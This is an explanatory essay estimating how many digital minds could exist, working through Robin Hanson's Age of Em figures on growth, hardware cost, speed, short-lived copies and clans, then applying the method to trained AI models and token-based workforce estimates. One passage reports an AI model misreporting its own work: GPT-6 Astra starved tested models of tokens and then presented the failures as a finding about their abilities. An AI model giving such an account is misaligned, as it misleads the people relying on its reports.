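These figures imply very different populations. A thousand clans of three million make three billion emulations. Three hundred clans the size of George's would make 2,100 trillion, 700,000 times as many. The Georges were probably just an illustration, but "trillions" quoted from Hanson is hard to interpret without knowing whether he was counting a clan, a city or the world.

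### A village of villages

One of the trillions has a definite origin. In a blog post, *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, Hanson noted that foragers typically lived in bands of about 30, farmers in villages of about 1,000, and people in industrial societies in metropolitan areas of about a million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before:

30² = 900

1,000² = 1 million

(1 million)² = 1 trillion

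The trillion is therefore the size of one community. Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few cities, so a trillion in each would make a world population of several trillion, at the top of the book's range.

Hanson gave a range of ten billion to a hundred trillion for the next community, which is the square of today's range of 100,000 to ten million. Repeated squaring magnifies small errors. Going from a band to the next era's city takes three squarings, which raises the band's size to the eighth power. A band of 20 leads to a city of 26 billion, and a band of 50 leads to a city of 39 trillion.

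He wrote that he had already arrived at about a trillion for other reasons. Emulations could take up much less space than people and meet in virtual reality without travelling, so congestion would limit their cities less. Those are good reasons to expect very large cities, but they don't imply any particular number.

Another of Hanson's historical patterns suggests far fewer emulations. He notes that the three eras contained similar numbers of people: about 20 billion born since 1750, 50 to 100 billion in the farming era, and a similar number in the million years or so before it. If the next era followed this pattern, 20 to 100 billion emulations would exist over its whole length, including temporary copies, which is too few to fill one city of a trillion. Hanson extrapolates the size of communities, the rate of growth and the length of eras, but not this pattern, which cannot hold if the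 pattern in community size does.

The community pattern also has to fail before long. The next city in the series would have a population of a trillion trillion. Reaching that would take another 40 doublings, and past eras saw only seven to ten each.

### Paying for a trillion copies

The economic case for large numbers is better. In Hanson's scenario, competition keeps wages within about a factor of four of hardware cost because employers have so many kinds of worker to choose from. If each of his thousand mental adjustments worked on each of the thousand scanned people, there would be a million kinds. A clan that asked for ten times its running costs would probably lose the job to another that was nearly as good.

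The remaining factor of four matters little for population estimates that range from billions to trillions. If employers spend a fixed amount on wages, paying four times the running cost instead of just the running cost reduces the workforce to a quarter.

The cost of a copy makes a much bigger difference. On Hanson's rough figures in IEEE Spectrum, taken as $1 million for the first copy and $1,000 for the millionth, it falls by about 29% each time the number of copies doubles. As a formula,

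cost of the nth copy = $1,000,000 / √n

Hanson did not extend the trend further, but if it continued, the billionth copy would cost about $32 and the trillionth would cost $1. All trillion would cost about $2 trillion, or 4% of the $50 trillion a year he gave for the world economy in 2008. If the cost instead stayed at $1,000, the same money would buy only two billion copies. Two rough guesses are not enough to show that the cost would keep falling as the number of copies doubled another 20 times, although costs often fall with experience.

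### Power and plumbing

Hanson wrote in the same article that an emulation's pay would cover a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space and a few watts of power. At three cubic centimetres each, a trillion emulations would need about three million cubic metres, or the volume of three Empire State Buildings. At three watts each, they would use three terawatts, which is most of the electricity the world now generates.

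All that power becomes heat. The heat a city produces grows with its volume, which increases faster than its outer surface, so a large city needs cooling throughout its interior. Hanson proposes carrying coolant to every part of the city through branching pipes, like blood vessels, which he estimates would fill about half of its volume. They might bring in a slurry of ice and take away water close to boiling. If liquid water came in just above freezing instead, removing three terawatts would take about 7,000 cubic metres a second, roughly the flow of the Danube where it reaches the sea. Melting ice would absorb additional heat and reduce the flow. The pipes only double the space needed, so power and water would limit the population long before space did.

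The typical emulation in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a human. If it were as efficient as a living brain, it would use 20 kilowatts, and a trillion of them would use about a thousand times as much power as the world does now. Hanson therefore relies on reversible computers, which he expects to use much less energy than a brain would at the same speed.

A reversible computer wastes less energy on each step if it takes the step more slowly. But slower hardware does less work, so its owner has to rent more of it. If r is the rent on the hardware per second, t is the time each step takes, and k sets the cost of energy and cooling, then

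cost per step = r × t + k / t

The cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, which is why Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware.

The lowest cost is 2√(rk), so making hardware a hundred times cheaper makes each step only ten times cheaper if energy and cooling costs don't fall. In the growth model, a hundredfold fall in the price of hardware increased the workforce from 29.5 billion to 2.95 trillion. With reversible computers and no progress on energy, the same price drop would increase the workforce only tenfold. In *Variations*, Hanson expects the energy used per operation to fall along with the price of hardware, and his estimate of trillions of workers depends on both.

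### An economy that doubles every month

For most of the book, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month. He bases this figure on the history of growth and on how fast factories can copy themselves, not on his own growth model, which gave a doubling time of 18 months, or just under six months with higher exponents.

By Hanson's estimates, the forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15. Growth therefore became some 250 times faster with farming and then 60 times faster with industry. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that another jump of this size would make the economy double in a week to a month, and he gives the same range in the book. But those ratios give longer times:

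15 years / 250 = about 3 weeks

15 years / 60 = 3 months

One month is still within the corrected range.

The other argument is about manufacturing. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes Hanson's estimate that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to make a mass of machines like the ones they contain. Hanson also cites a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took as long, or in five weeks if it took ten times longer.

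Past eras lasted seven to ten doublings, which would take less than a year at one doubling a month. Hanson gives the emulation economy a year or two before something even stranger replaces it. Ten billion emulations that doubled in number every month would pass a trillion in seven months, so "many billions" and "perhaps trillions" could describe the beginning and end of the same era. Alexander also puts the population in the trillions within a few years of the first emulation. At one doubling a month, a single emulation would become a trillion in 40 months, if there were enough hardware to run them all.

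### Two jumps and one slow power station

Three eras have only two transitions between them, which is very little to extrapolate from. Suppose the next jump in growth is drawn from the same distribution as the last two, and that the logarithms of such jumps follow a bell curve. The standard formula then gives a 50% chance that the new doubling time will be between about two weeks and five months. The 95% range runs from less than a second to about 800,000 years.

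Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that there will be another jump and that Hanson divided history into the right eras. He chose them after looking at the data, and he suggests in IEEE Spectrum that there may have been two earlier eras, for the growth of brains and of the universe. He calls his predictions "clearly fantastic" and notes that they rest on only a few data points. The pattern is a reason to take the possibility of much faster growth seriously, but it gives little reason to prefer one month to one year, and it doesn't involve emulations. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later passage in which Hanson used the same pattern to predict a transition driven by AI, which might be emulations or something more alien.

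The factory argument is based on measurable things, but it leaves out most of the economy. A machine shop can copy its own machines in a month only because other people supply the steel, chips and electricity. For the whole economy to double in a month, those supplies have to double too.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* applies this reasoning to energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it generates the energy used to make it in ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than the panels can supply the energy to make more panels. Doubling every month would require power stations that generate the energy used to build them within about 44 days, even if all their output went into building more.

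Capital is limited in the same way. In an economy that doubles every month, all the buildings, machines and computers together can be worth no more than about six weeks of output, even if nobody consumes anything. In rich countries today they are worth several years of output. Hanson expects emulations to use short-lived modular buildings and less durable equipment, which would reduce the capital needed, and tireless workers would get more out of each machine. But a reduction from years of output to weeks would be hard to achieve.

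Later writers who take rapid growth seriously have mostly chosen slower rates. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, but only with nanotechnology. It estimates that with current physical technology and fully automated thinking, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. At that rate, going from ten billion emulations to a trillion would take seven years instead of seven months. Erdil and Besiroglu examined whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, while Hanson's doubling time of one month is a speed-up of 180 times.

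### Caplan's bottlenecks

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in his review at Econlib. He thought hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it. Zoning rules alone might be enough, since even the most welcoming governments have plenty of regulations. Natural resources and good locations would also run short, and if emulations were bad at any essential task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In a later Econlib summary, he wrote that the economy would never double in a year, let alone a month.

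Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed those transitions, but people eventually overcame them. Regulation might delay the emulation economy too, and his book is about what happens afterwards. He also doubted that obstacles would last forever when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world.

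Caplan replied (Econlib, 2016) that faster growth means meeting obstacles at an ever faster rate, so overcoming some of them is not enough. He thought Hanson was applying growth theory mechanically to a situation it was never designed for, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him. He could accept a 1% chance of emulations within a century, but thought that even if they arrived, one in a million was a generous probability for the economy doubling monthly.

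A probability of one in a million is too confident. World economic growth has twice sped up by a factor of 60 or more, and each speedup would have looked absurd to almost everyone alive beforehand. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck could not double in a year with advanced enough technology, and Caplan's list of zoning, resources and location doesn't really answer him. But Caplan is right that the slowest essential input limits how fast the economy can grow, and a doubling time of a year is much easier to defend than one of a month.

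The growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since made the bottleneck argument formally, in a paper that Coey (2026) discusses in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In their model, "weak links" in production hold back the gains from AI, so output is only 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might not be detectable until some time after 2100.

Even with slow growth, there could be trillions of emulations. Suppose the economy grows at twice today's rate, the most Caplan could imagine, and doubles every seven and a half years. If the price of hardware keeps halving every two years and wages keep the same share of output, the emulation workforce grows by about 44% a year, compounded continuously. If energy costs fell as well, it would grow from ten billion to a trillion in a little over ten years. Caplan's objection is therefore a much stronger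 argument against Hanson's timetable than against his population estimate.

A reader named Bill Woolsey asked what all these emulations would produce and for whom, a problem that does affect the headcount. Hanson answered in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Woolsey later asked why the humans who owned everything would let so many resources go into adding emulations.

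The usual explanation for why the number of emulations would keep growing is that growth makes their owners richer. An investor who puts all her returns into more hardware will soon own more than one who spends them, even if neither cares how many emulations exist. This works as long as the extra emulations produce something that people, or other emulations, will eventually pay for. If the owners would rather spend their returns on a comfortable retirement, the population could stop growing while there was still plenty of room for more.

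### Docile workers

Caplan also thought that owners would copy the most docile people they could find and treat them as slaves, using pain and the threat of death to make them work. If so, he said, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that slavery has been rare in history and that neither slavery nor docility makes workers especially productive today. Caplan cited Stalin's nuclear scientists as a counterexample, since they worked in fear of execution and quickly produced a bomb.

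This disagreement matters for what the emulations' lives would be like, but it hardly affects how many there would be. Hanson pointed out in *My Questions For Bryan* that rapid population growth and low wages do not depend on how robot-like the workers are. He had already said that slavery would not change the numbers in his growth model.

Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics but expected the workers to lose much of what makes them human. Employers could give every emulation the equivalent of a powerful stimulant, suppress its interest in sex, or take control of the part of its brain that registers reward, so that it never wanted to do anything but work. Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive, because breaks and wandering thoughts help people notice problems and opportunities, and love and friendship help them work together.

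If Alexander is right, each emulation would do more work, so the economy would need fewer of them for the same output. The emulations in the book already work at least half their waking hours, so taking away all their leisure could at most double the work each one does while awake. Work that required a trillion emulations would then still require at least 500 billion.

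## Speed and short-lived copies: why a headcount does not measure work

The totals in *The Age of Em* count separate minds, whatever their speed. If cost is proportional to speed, hardware for a billion emulations at human speed could run any of the populations below, and each population would do the same total amount of thinking.

| Speed relative to a human | Headcount | Speed-weighted population | Time an eight-hour working day takes |
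|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 11 months |
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 29 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.03 seconds |

According to *Variations*, the first emulations run at about human speed, but most soon run at a common speed of about 1,000 times human speed, give or take a factor of four. The hardware in the example could run four million emulations at the low end of that range, 250 times human speed, but only 250,000 at the high end, 4,000 times human speed.

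### Why twice the speed costs about twice as much

A brain is made of a great many slow parts working at once. According to *Scales*, another chapter of the book, real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needs 10,000 of those switching cycles to work out whether one neuron fires, a circuit that models only that neuron could run about a million times faster than the real one:

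0.02 seconds / (10,000 × 1.5 × 10^-12 seconds) = 1.3 million

At human speed, the same circuit would have time to serve about a million neurons in turn. An emulation with 86 billion neurons would need roughly 86,000 circuits to run at human speed and 86 million to run 1,000 times faster. Running faster takes more circuits of the same kind, so the cost rises in proportion to the speed.

A faster emulation also needs faster signals between its neurons. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. But the emulation could speed up by that much only if its hardware were the size of a brain. In a data centre 100 metres across, signals would have to travel several hundred times as far, which would limit the emulation to about 2,000 times human speed even if the network equipment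 added no delay. Hanson's range of a million therefore requires compact machines, probably built specially for emulation.

Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which an emulation's cost is still nearly proportional to its speed. In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that above this speed each 1% of extra speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and that the premium becomes infinite at some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed.

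The earlier formula for reversible computers suggests how large the premium could be. In that formula, hardware and energy cost the same at the cheapest speed. If the owner can't divide the work any further and instead makes each step ten times quicker, the hardware cost per step falls to a tenth, but the energy cost rises tenfold. Each step then costs about five times as much, so running ten times as fast costs about 50 times as much per hour. Expensive energy and cooling could also make the top cheap speed lower than a million.

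### Why Hanson expects about 1,000 times human speed

Hanson arrives at 1,000 by weighing the delays in talking to distant colleagues against the risk that a job will change before a career is over. People react in about a tenth of a second. Two emulations in virtual reality will not notice the distance between them if a signal can travel there and back within one reaction time. At the speed of light, this gives

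greatest distance = 15,000 kilometres / speed relative to a human

Colleagues have to be within about 1,000 kilometres of each other at 16 times human speed, within 15 kilometres (roughly in the same city) at 1,000 times, and within 15 metres at a million times.

One argument for higher speeds is that a worker's training stays useful for more of its career. Hanson expects an emulation to have a useful career of perhaps a century of its own experience, in an economy that doubles every month. At 1,000 times human speed, a month feels like 83 years, so a worker can learn a trade and practise it for most of a career before the economy doubles once. At human speed, the economy would double 1,200 times during the same career, and training would soon be out of date.

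This argument depends on the economy doubling every month, which is one of the book's weaker assumptions. If the economy doubled every year, an emulation running at about 80 times human speed would see change as slowly as one running at 1,000 times human speed would with monthly doubling. Emulations could still run at 1,000 times human speed and talk across a city, but they would have less reason to. If they ran at 80 times human speed instead, the same hardware would run about 12 times as many of them.

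Some jobs need other speeds, because an emulation that deals with humans all day would run at about human speed, and one that controls a machine would match the machine's speed. Emulations that often talk to each other need similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times faster than the one below. He also expects the typical speed to fall gradually as cities spread out and signals take longer to cross them, which would make the headcount grow faster than the amount of work.

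### How slow is still worth paying for?

At the bottom of the range, memory sets the limit. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explained this with two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice as much computing, but both need the same amount of memory to hold the contents of their minds. In symbols, with s for speed relative to a human,

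hourly cost = C × s + M

where C is the hourly cost of computing at human speed and M is the hourly cost of memory. Halving the speed halves only the first term. The two terms are equal when s = M / C, and below that speed an emulation gives up experience while saving very little money.

In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson used Grace's figures to put this speed between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. At the middle estimate, one second of experience takes about 320 years. An emulation that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

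The prices in AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) suggest a much higher limit. A brain probably stores 10 to 100 terabytes. Storing that much cost $300 to $3,000, or 0.7 to 7 cents an hour if the disks last five years. AI Impacts put the matching cost of computing at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, based on how quickly computers pass information around a network. The slowest useful speed would then be between one twenty-millionth and one seventy-thousandth of human speed, at least 500 times Hanson's middle estimate.

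Other estimates of the computing cost ranged from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour. At $1 trillion, the slowest useful speed is close to Hanson's lowest figure. At $3, it is between 1/430 and 1/43 of human speed, and the first row of the table is wrong. The money that runs a billion emulations at human speed would run only 40 billion to 300 billion at a thousandth of that speed, instead of a trillion, because most of the money would go on memory.

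Hanson took some comfort that the ratio of memory cost to computing cost had barely changed in four decades. But processing power in the largest supercomputers has grown about 80 times as much as memory since 2004. If prices follow the same pattern, the slowest useful speed will keep rising.

The estimates also use the price of disks, which are too slow to run a mind continuously at anything like human speed. An emulation stored on disk could instead run in bursts. If it ran at human speed for one hour in every thousand, it would average a thousandth of human speed, and others could use the processors the rest of the time. Running it slowly while keeping it in chip memory would save much less. The spiking-neuron emulation described earlier filled the memory of 100,000 H100 chips even at a twenty-fifth of human speed, and slowing it further would not free any of them.

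### Would a few very fast minds do better?

If thinking costs the same at any speed up to a million times human speed, it is not clear why anyone would hire 1,000 lawyers instead of one lawyer running 1,000 times faster. The thousand must each read the case, then divide up the work and explain their parts to one another. The fast lawyer reads it once and needs only one memory. She can do all their tasks one after another, as well as work that can't be divided among them. Taken to its limit, this argument implies a thousand emulations instead of a billion, as in the table's last row.

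Hanson suggests that one very fast emulation could fill the top thousand or more management jobs in a large organisation, or write every part of a complicated program. But he notes that one worker doing several jobs is probably less suited to each and loses time switching between them.

Communication between processors may also limit how fast an emulation can run. If the modelled brain is divided into cubes with one processor each, running it 1,000 times faster takes 1,000 times as many processors, so each cube is a tenth as wide. Calculations happen throughout a cube but signals cross its surface, so each processor must exchange ten times as many signals per calculation. The long fibres that directly join distant regions of a real brain would make the problem worse. Eventually the processors spend nearly all their time waiting for one another, and adding more does not help. Feng and colleagues'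 simulation, which sustained only about 1% of its hardware's peak speed, suggests that this could happen well below a million times human speed. Quicker circuits would help, but they would use much more energy, as already described.

Hanson also expects faster emulations to concentrate in city centres, close to the colleagues they talk to. These locations would be expensive and the hardest to cool. A mind that works mostly alone could avoid paying for a central location, and he thinks the very fastest would often be on the outskirts.

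Speed is less useful when the work involves waiting. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour experiment would feel like six weeks, and at a million times human speed it would feel like 114 years. The emulation could pause and let someone else use the hardware, but the experiment would not finish any sooner.

Fast minds would also reach Hanson's limit on careers quickly. If a mind is useful for about a century of experience, one running at a million times human speed wears out in 53 minutes. The fast lawyer could do the work of two or three ordinary careers, but replacing 1,000 lawyers for 40 years each would take 40,000 years of experience. Her employer would have to keep restarting her from a backup with no memory of recent cases.

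The case for a few fast minds is therefore strong for a single difficult problem whose steps must be done in order, such as a proof or the design of a large program. It is much weaker for plumbing or for a million unrelated contracts. Some fields might employ a thousandth of the people that a human-speed estimate would suggest, while others might employ about as many as before.

### Rested copies and spurs

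Speed-weighted population counts every hour of experience as equally useful, but people get tired, bored and distracted, and they do no work while asleep. Shulman proposed a way to avoid these losses in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). An operator would save an emulation when it is at its most productive, start a copy from that file for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done so that the next fresh copy can use the hardware. For a longer job, one copy would first learn what it needs to know, and the operator would then save it again and use the new file for the remaining subtasks.

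Shulman thought short-lived copies might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The estimate is reasonable, because a person who works eight hours a day works only a third of the time, so copies that do nothing but work would triple the output of the same hardware. If they were also 50% more productive than the average worker, output would rise by a factor of 4.5.

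Hanson's spurs work similarly, and he estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. His example is a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the past 20 years. Every morning, a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. Together they did 2,000 hours of work for every 22 hours of rest, so about 99% of their hardware time was spent on plumbing.

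The drawback is that when spurs end or retire, they take what they have learned with them, such as a better way to fix a boiler. Customers and colleagues also dislike being forgotten, so Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams that work together and then end or retire together. He still expects spurs to do most of the work. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that most emulations would last only a few hours before ending or retiring.

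A billion spurs at human speed would therefore do the work of two or three billion emulations that sleep and take evenings off. Dividing the available hardware by the hardware each copy needs gives one billion whether or not the copies rest. If each spur lasts an hour, keeping a billion running all year takes almost nine trillion of them, so counting every copy that exists during the year would change the total even more.

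All this assumes that spurs will cooperate. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow doubted that they would in *Robin Hanson's Ems* (Computational Complexity, 2016), because emulations with ordinary human feelings might not want a short life followed by a long retirement. Hanson replied that he was relying more on culture than on rationality, because a culture can push people to accept what it requires of them.

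Shulman mentioned a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. But he noted that the question was about a copy that carries on from the original. A deleted spur leaves behind only other copies, none of which remembers its last few hours. The selection argument from Hanson's 1994 essay is more convincing, because a clan that refuses to make spurs needs two or three times as much hardware for the same work, so it will lose its customers to a clan that makes them.

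### Retirees: many minds, almost no work

Spurs that don't want to end could retire to a very slow speed. Running at 1% of working speed costs 1% as much, so retirement can be extremely cheap. Counting these retirees could make the headcount almost meaningless as a measure of work.

Suppose a billion spurs are working at human speed at any time, and each retires after an eight-hour shift to a millionth of that speed. Three billion would retire every day, or about 1.1 trillion a year. Running a year's retirees would take as much hardware as 1.1 million emulations at human speed, about 0.1% of what the working spurs use. After a year, the headcount would be about a thousand times higher, but the economy would do almost exactly the same amount of work.

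Storage would be a much bigger expense. At AI Impacts' lowest figure of $300 per brain, disks for 1.1 trillion retirees would cost about $330 trillion. But a spur differs from its original only by a few hours of experience. Saving just the differences could make storage far cheaper, much as copies of a trained model can share one set of weights.

Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, because they notice little, have little influence and are easy to ignore. He also thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and that votes could be weighted by speed instead. In the example, retirees would outnumber workers by a thousand to one but would have about 0.1% of the weighted vote.

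### How far copies would act as one body

Shulman mainly argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. When pay is barely enough to live on, a group that gets slightly more work out of its hardware can bid up the rent until its rivals cannot afford to exist. A group whose members accept deletion would have that advantage.

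A superorganism could also improve its workers over time by training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. It could stop its workers' values from drifting apart by regularly replacing them with fresh copies. Shulman imagined a government using such copies as police, with perhaps one for every other resident.

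In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answered that successful species and organisations share values closely on a small scale, such as within a team or firm, but much less across a whole nation. Keeping everyone's values the same takes a lot of effort, and people who agree about values can still coordinate badly. Relying on brief copies of one template would also hold back innovation. Copies that specialise in different jobs get better at them, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn into one mind. The template that is best on average could be worse at every job than the copy that specialises in that job.

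Hanson thought contracts and property rights could achieve most of Shulman's gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, and this would not require devotion to a group. He concluded that emulation organisations might be somewhat larger than ours, but that the argument did not imply they would grow to include a whole civilisation.

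Hanson's argument about scale is the stronger one. But the severalfold gain in output does not require a superorganism, and his spurs achieve much of it. Estimates of how much work the hardware can do should therefore include the gain even if clans stay fairly loose.

It is hard to predict how united a clan would be. In a passage that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson suggests that copies who make a plan together before splitting up will tend to feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagree will feel like different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement. Caplan expects owners to choose robot-like workers, so he sees little role for disagreement.

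Shulman pointed out that a superorganism, a very united clan of copies, could keep the population smaller by limiting its own numbers to keep its profits high, and it would not need the law to prevent unauthorised copying. In the earlier example, competition produced 100 billion copies at a rent of $1,000 a year each. A superorganism that controlled all of the labour would earn the most by running only 25 billion copies and charging $2,000 a year for each. It could keep the price that high only if its rivals' costs were at least twice its own. If Hanson is right that ordinary contracts would give rivals most of the same advantages, the rivals would undercut it, and the population would move back towards 100 billion.

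## Trained AI models: dividing hardware by the cost of a copy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived. Trained models came first. By late 2026 companies were using them to write software and help run research, and nobody had emulated even a mouse brain.

Much of Hanson's method still applies, because a trained model is also a file that its owner can copy almost for free. The file consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer that pays once to teach a model tax law gets that knowledge in every copy, much as a clan shares the cost of training one emulated lawyer. Hardware still limits how many copies can run at once. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than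 supply.

The number of digital workers is therefore still the available hardware divided by the hardware needed to run each copy. But that requirement is harder to estimate for a trained model than for an emulation, and it varies in different ways.

### How much of a worker is one copy?

A copy of a lawyer can do one lawyer's work. A copy of a model might do the work of ten lawyers on one task and be useless at the next, so someone has to measure how many people it can replace. If all the hardware H worked on a single task,

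workers = H / c(task)

where c(task) is the computing needed to do that task as well and as fast as one person. If the model can't do the task at all, c is infinite, and no amount of hardware adds up to one worker.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well the company's agents do work that its researchers delegate to them, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the results. In October, agents finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Success also varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving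 inference (running a trained model).

Counting the agents would greatly overstate how much labour they supply. On an average day, each OpenAI researcher had agents running for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are worth ten without them. Those six would replace four colleagues by running about 34 agent workdays a day, so an agent's workday would be worth roughly 0.12 of a researcher's. This figure is rough because the question was hypothetical and agents spend some of their running time unproductively.

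Anthropic estimates, partly from its Claude model's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI measures something different, so the two companies' percentages can't be compared directly, and neither can be converted into a number of workers without further assumptions.

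An emulation of a good employee should meet the employer's standards as soon as it starts, but a trained model may be unable to replace a worker even if it has top benchmark scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorers on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

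In an earlier round of the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best result, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. This is less useful than it sounds because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person would have to find and fix a mistake like that before anyone could use the work.

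When a model reaches the standard required for a task, the number of workers available for it can jump from zero to whatever the hardware allows. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Hanson expected emulations to reach the required standard for most jobs at about the same time, whereas trained models are reaching it task by task, and their progress is becoming harder to track. The evaluation group METR made this point about AI research in a November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

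### Counting workers in tokens

One way to estimate a workforce of trained models is to compare the tokens they produce with the amount of thinking a person does. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* did this in October 2025. It estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips to run models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day after allowing for chips running well below their rated speed. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Epoch combined the token count these figures imply with an estimate based on ChatGPT's message traffic, and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day.

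It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one,

19 trillion / 240,000 = about 80 million workers

The other conversion uses software tasks that METR has timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per task, and Epoch treated each task as an hour of human work. An eight-hour day would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would supply only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

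The range is wide partly because how much human thinking a token replaces depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a page using far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take, but it may need many more to debug a program. Epoch also limited its estimate to tasks that AI could already do, so the 7 million workers could not have taken over 7 million whole jobs.

Epoch's token-based estimate doesn't depend on how much computing a brain does. Epoch compared it with the older method of dividing hardware by 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain, which gives about 100,000 workers. By Epoch's own figures, that is 60 to 70 times smaller than its estimate, not about 500 times smaller as it said. Even the corrected ratio overstates the gap, because the older method counts minds running day and night, while Epoch's estimate counts people who work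 eight hours a day. For eight-hour workers, the older method gives about 350,000, a twentieth of Epoch's estimate.

Turning this around gives the computing that one GPT-5 worker needed while at work:

10^25 FLOP / (7 million workers × 28,800 seconds) = about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The brain-based method would therefore have underestimated the workforce by a factor of about 20 for the tasks GPT-5 could do. It would also have predicted hundreds of thousands of workers for the tasks GPT-5 couldn't do, when the actual number was zero.

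### Sharing one set of weights

Emulations that have lived apart for years have different memories, so each needs its own stored connections. Copies of a model can share a single set of weights. Each copy needs separate memory only for the text it is working on and the calculations it has saved about that text. If W is the memory for the weights and k is the working memory for each copy, then n copies need

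W + n × k

whereas n emulations of size W would need n × W.

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, each copy needs 10 gigabytes of working memory, and the computer has 20 terabytes. The computer can hold 1,900 copies if they share one set of weights, but only 19 if each needs its own. Sharing helps less when copies work with very long documents, because the working memory each copy needs grows with the length of the text.

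Sharing also saves time. To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If 100 copies run together, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. The same hardware can therefore produce many more tokens in total by running many copies at moderate speed than by running a few very fast.

A test by MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, shows how large the difference can be. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports the results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a large AI computer. The last two columns of the table below convert them using Epoch's figure for human thinking, which is about 8.3 tokens a second, again assuming that a model's token is equal to a human one.

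| Requests running at once | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second | Speed relative to a human | Speed-weighted population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 31.9 | 48,929 | 3.8 | 5,900 |
| 5 | 160.9 | 804 | 19 | 97 |

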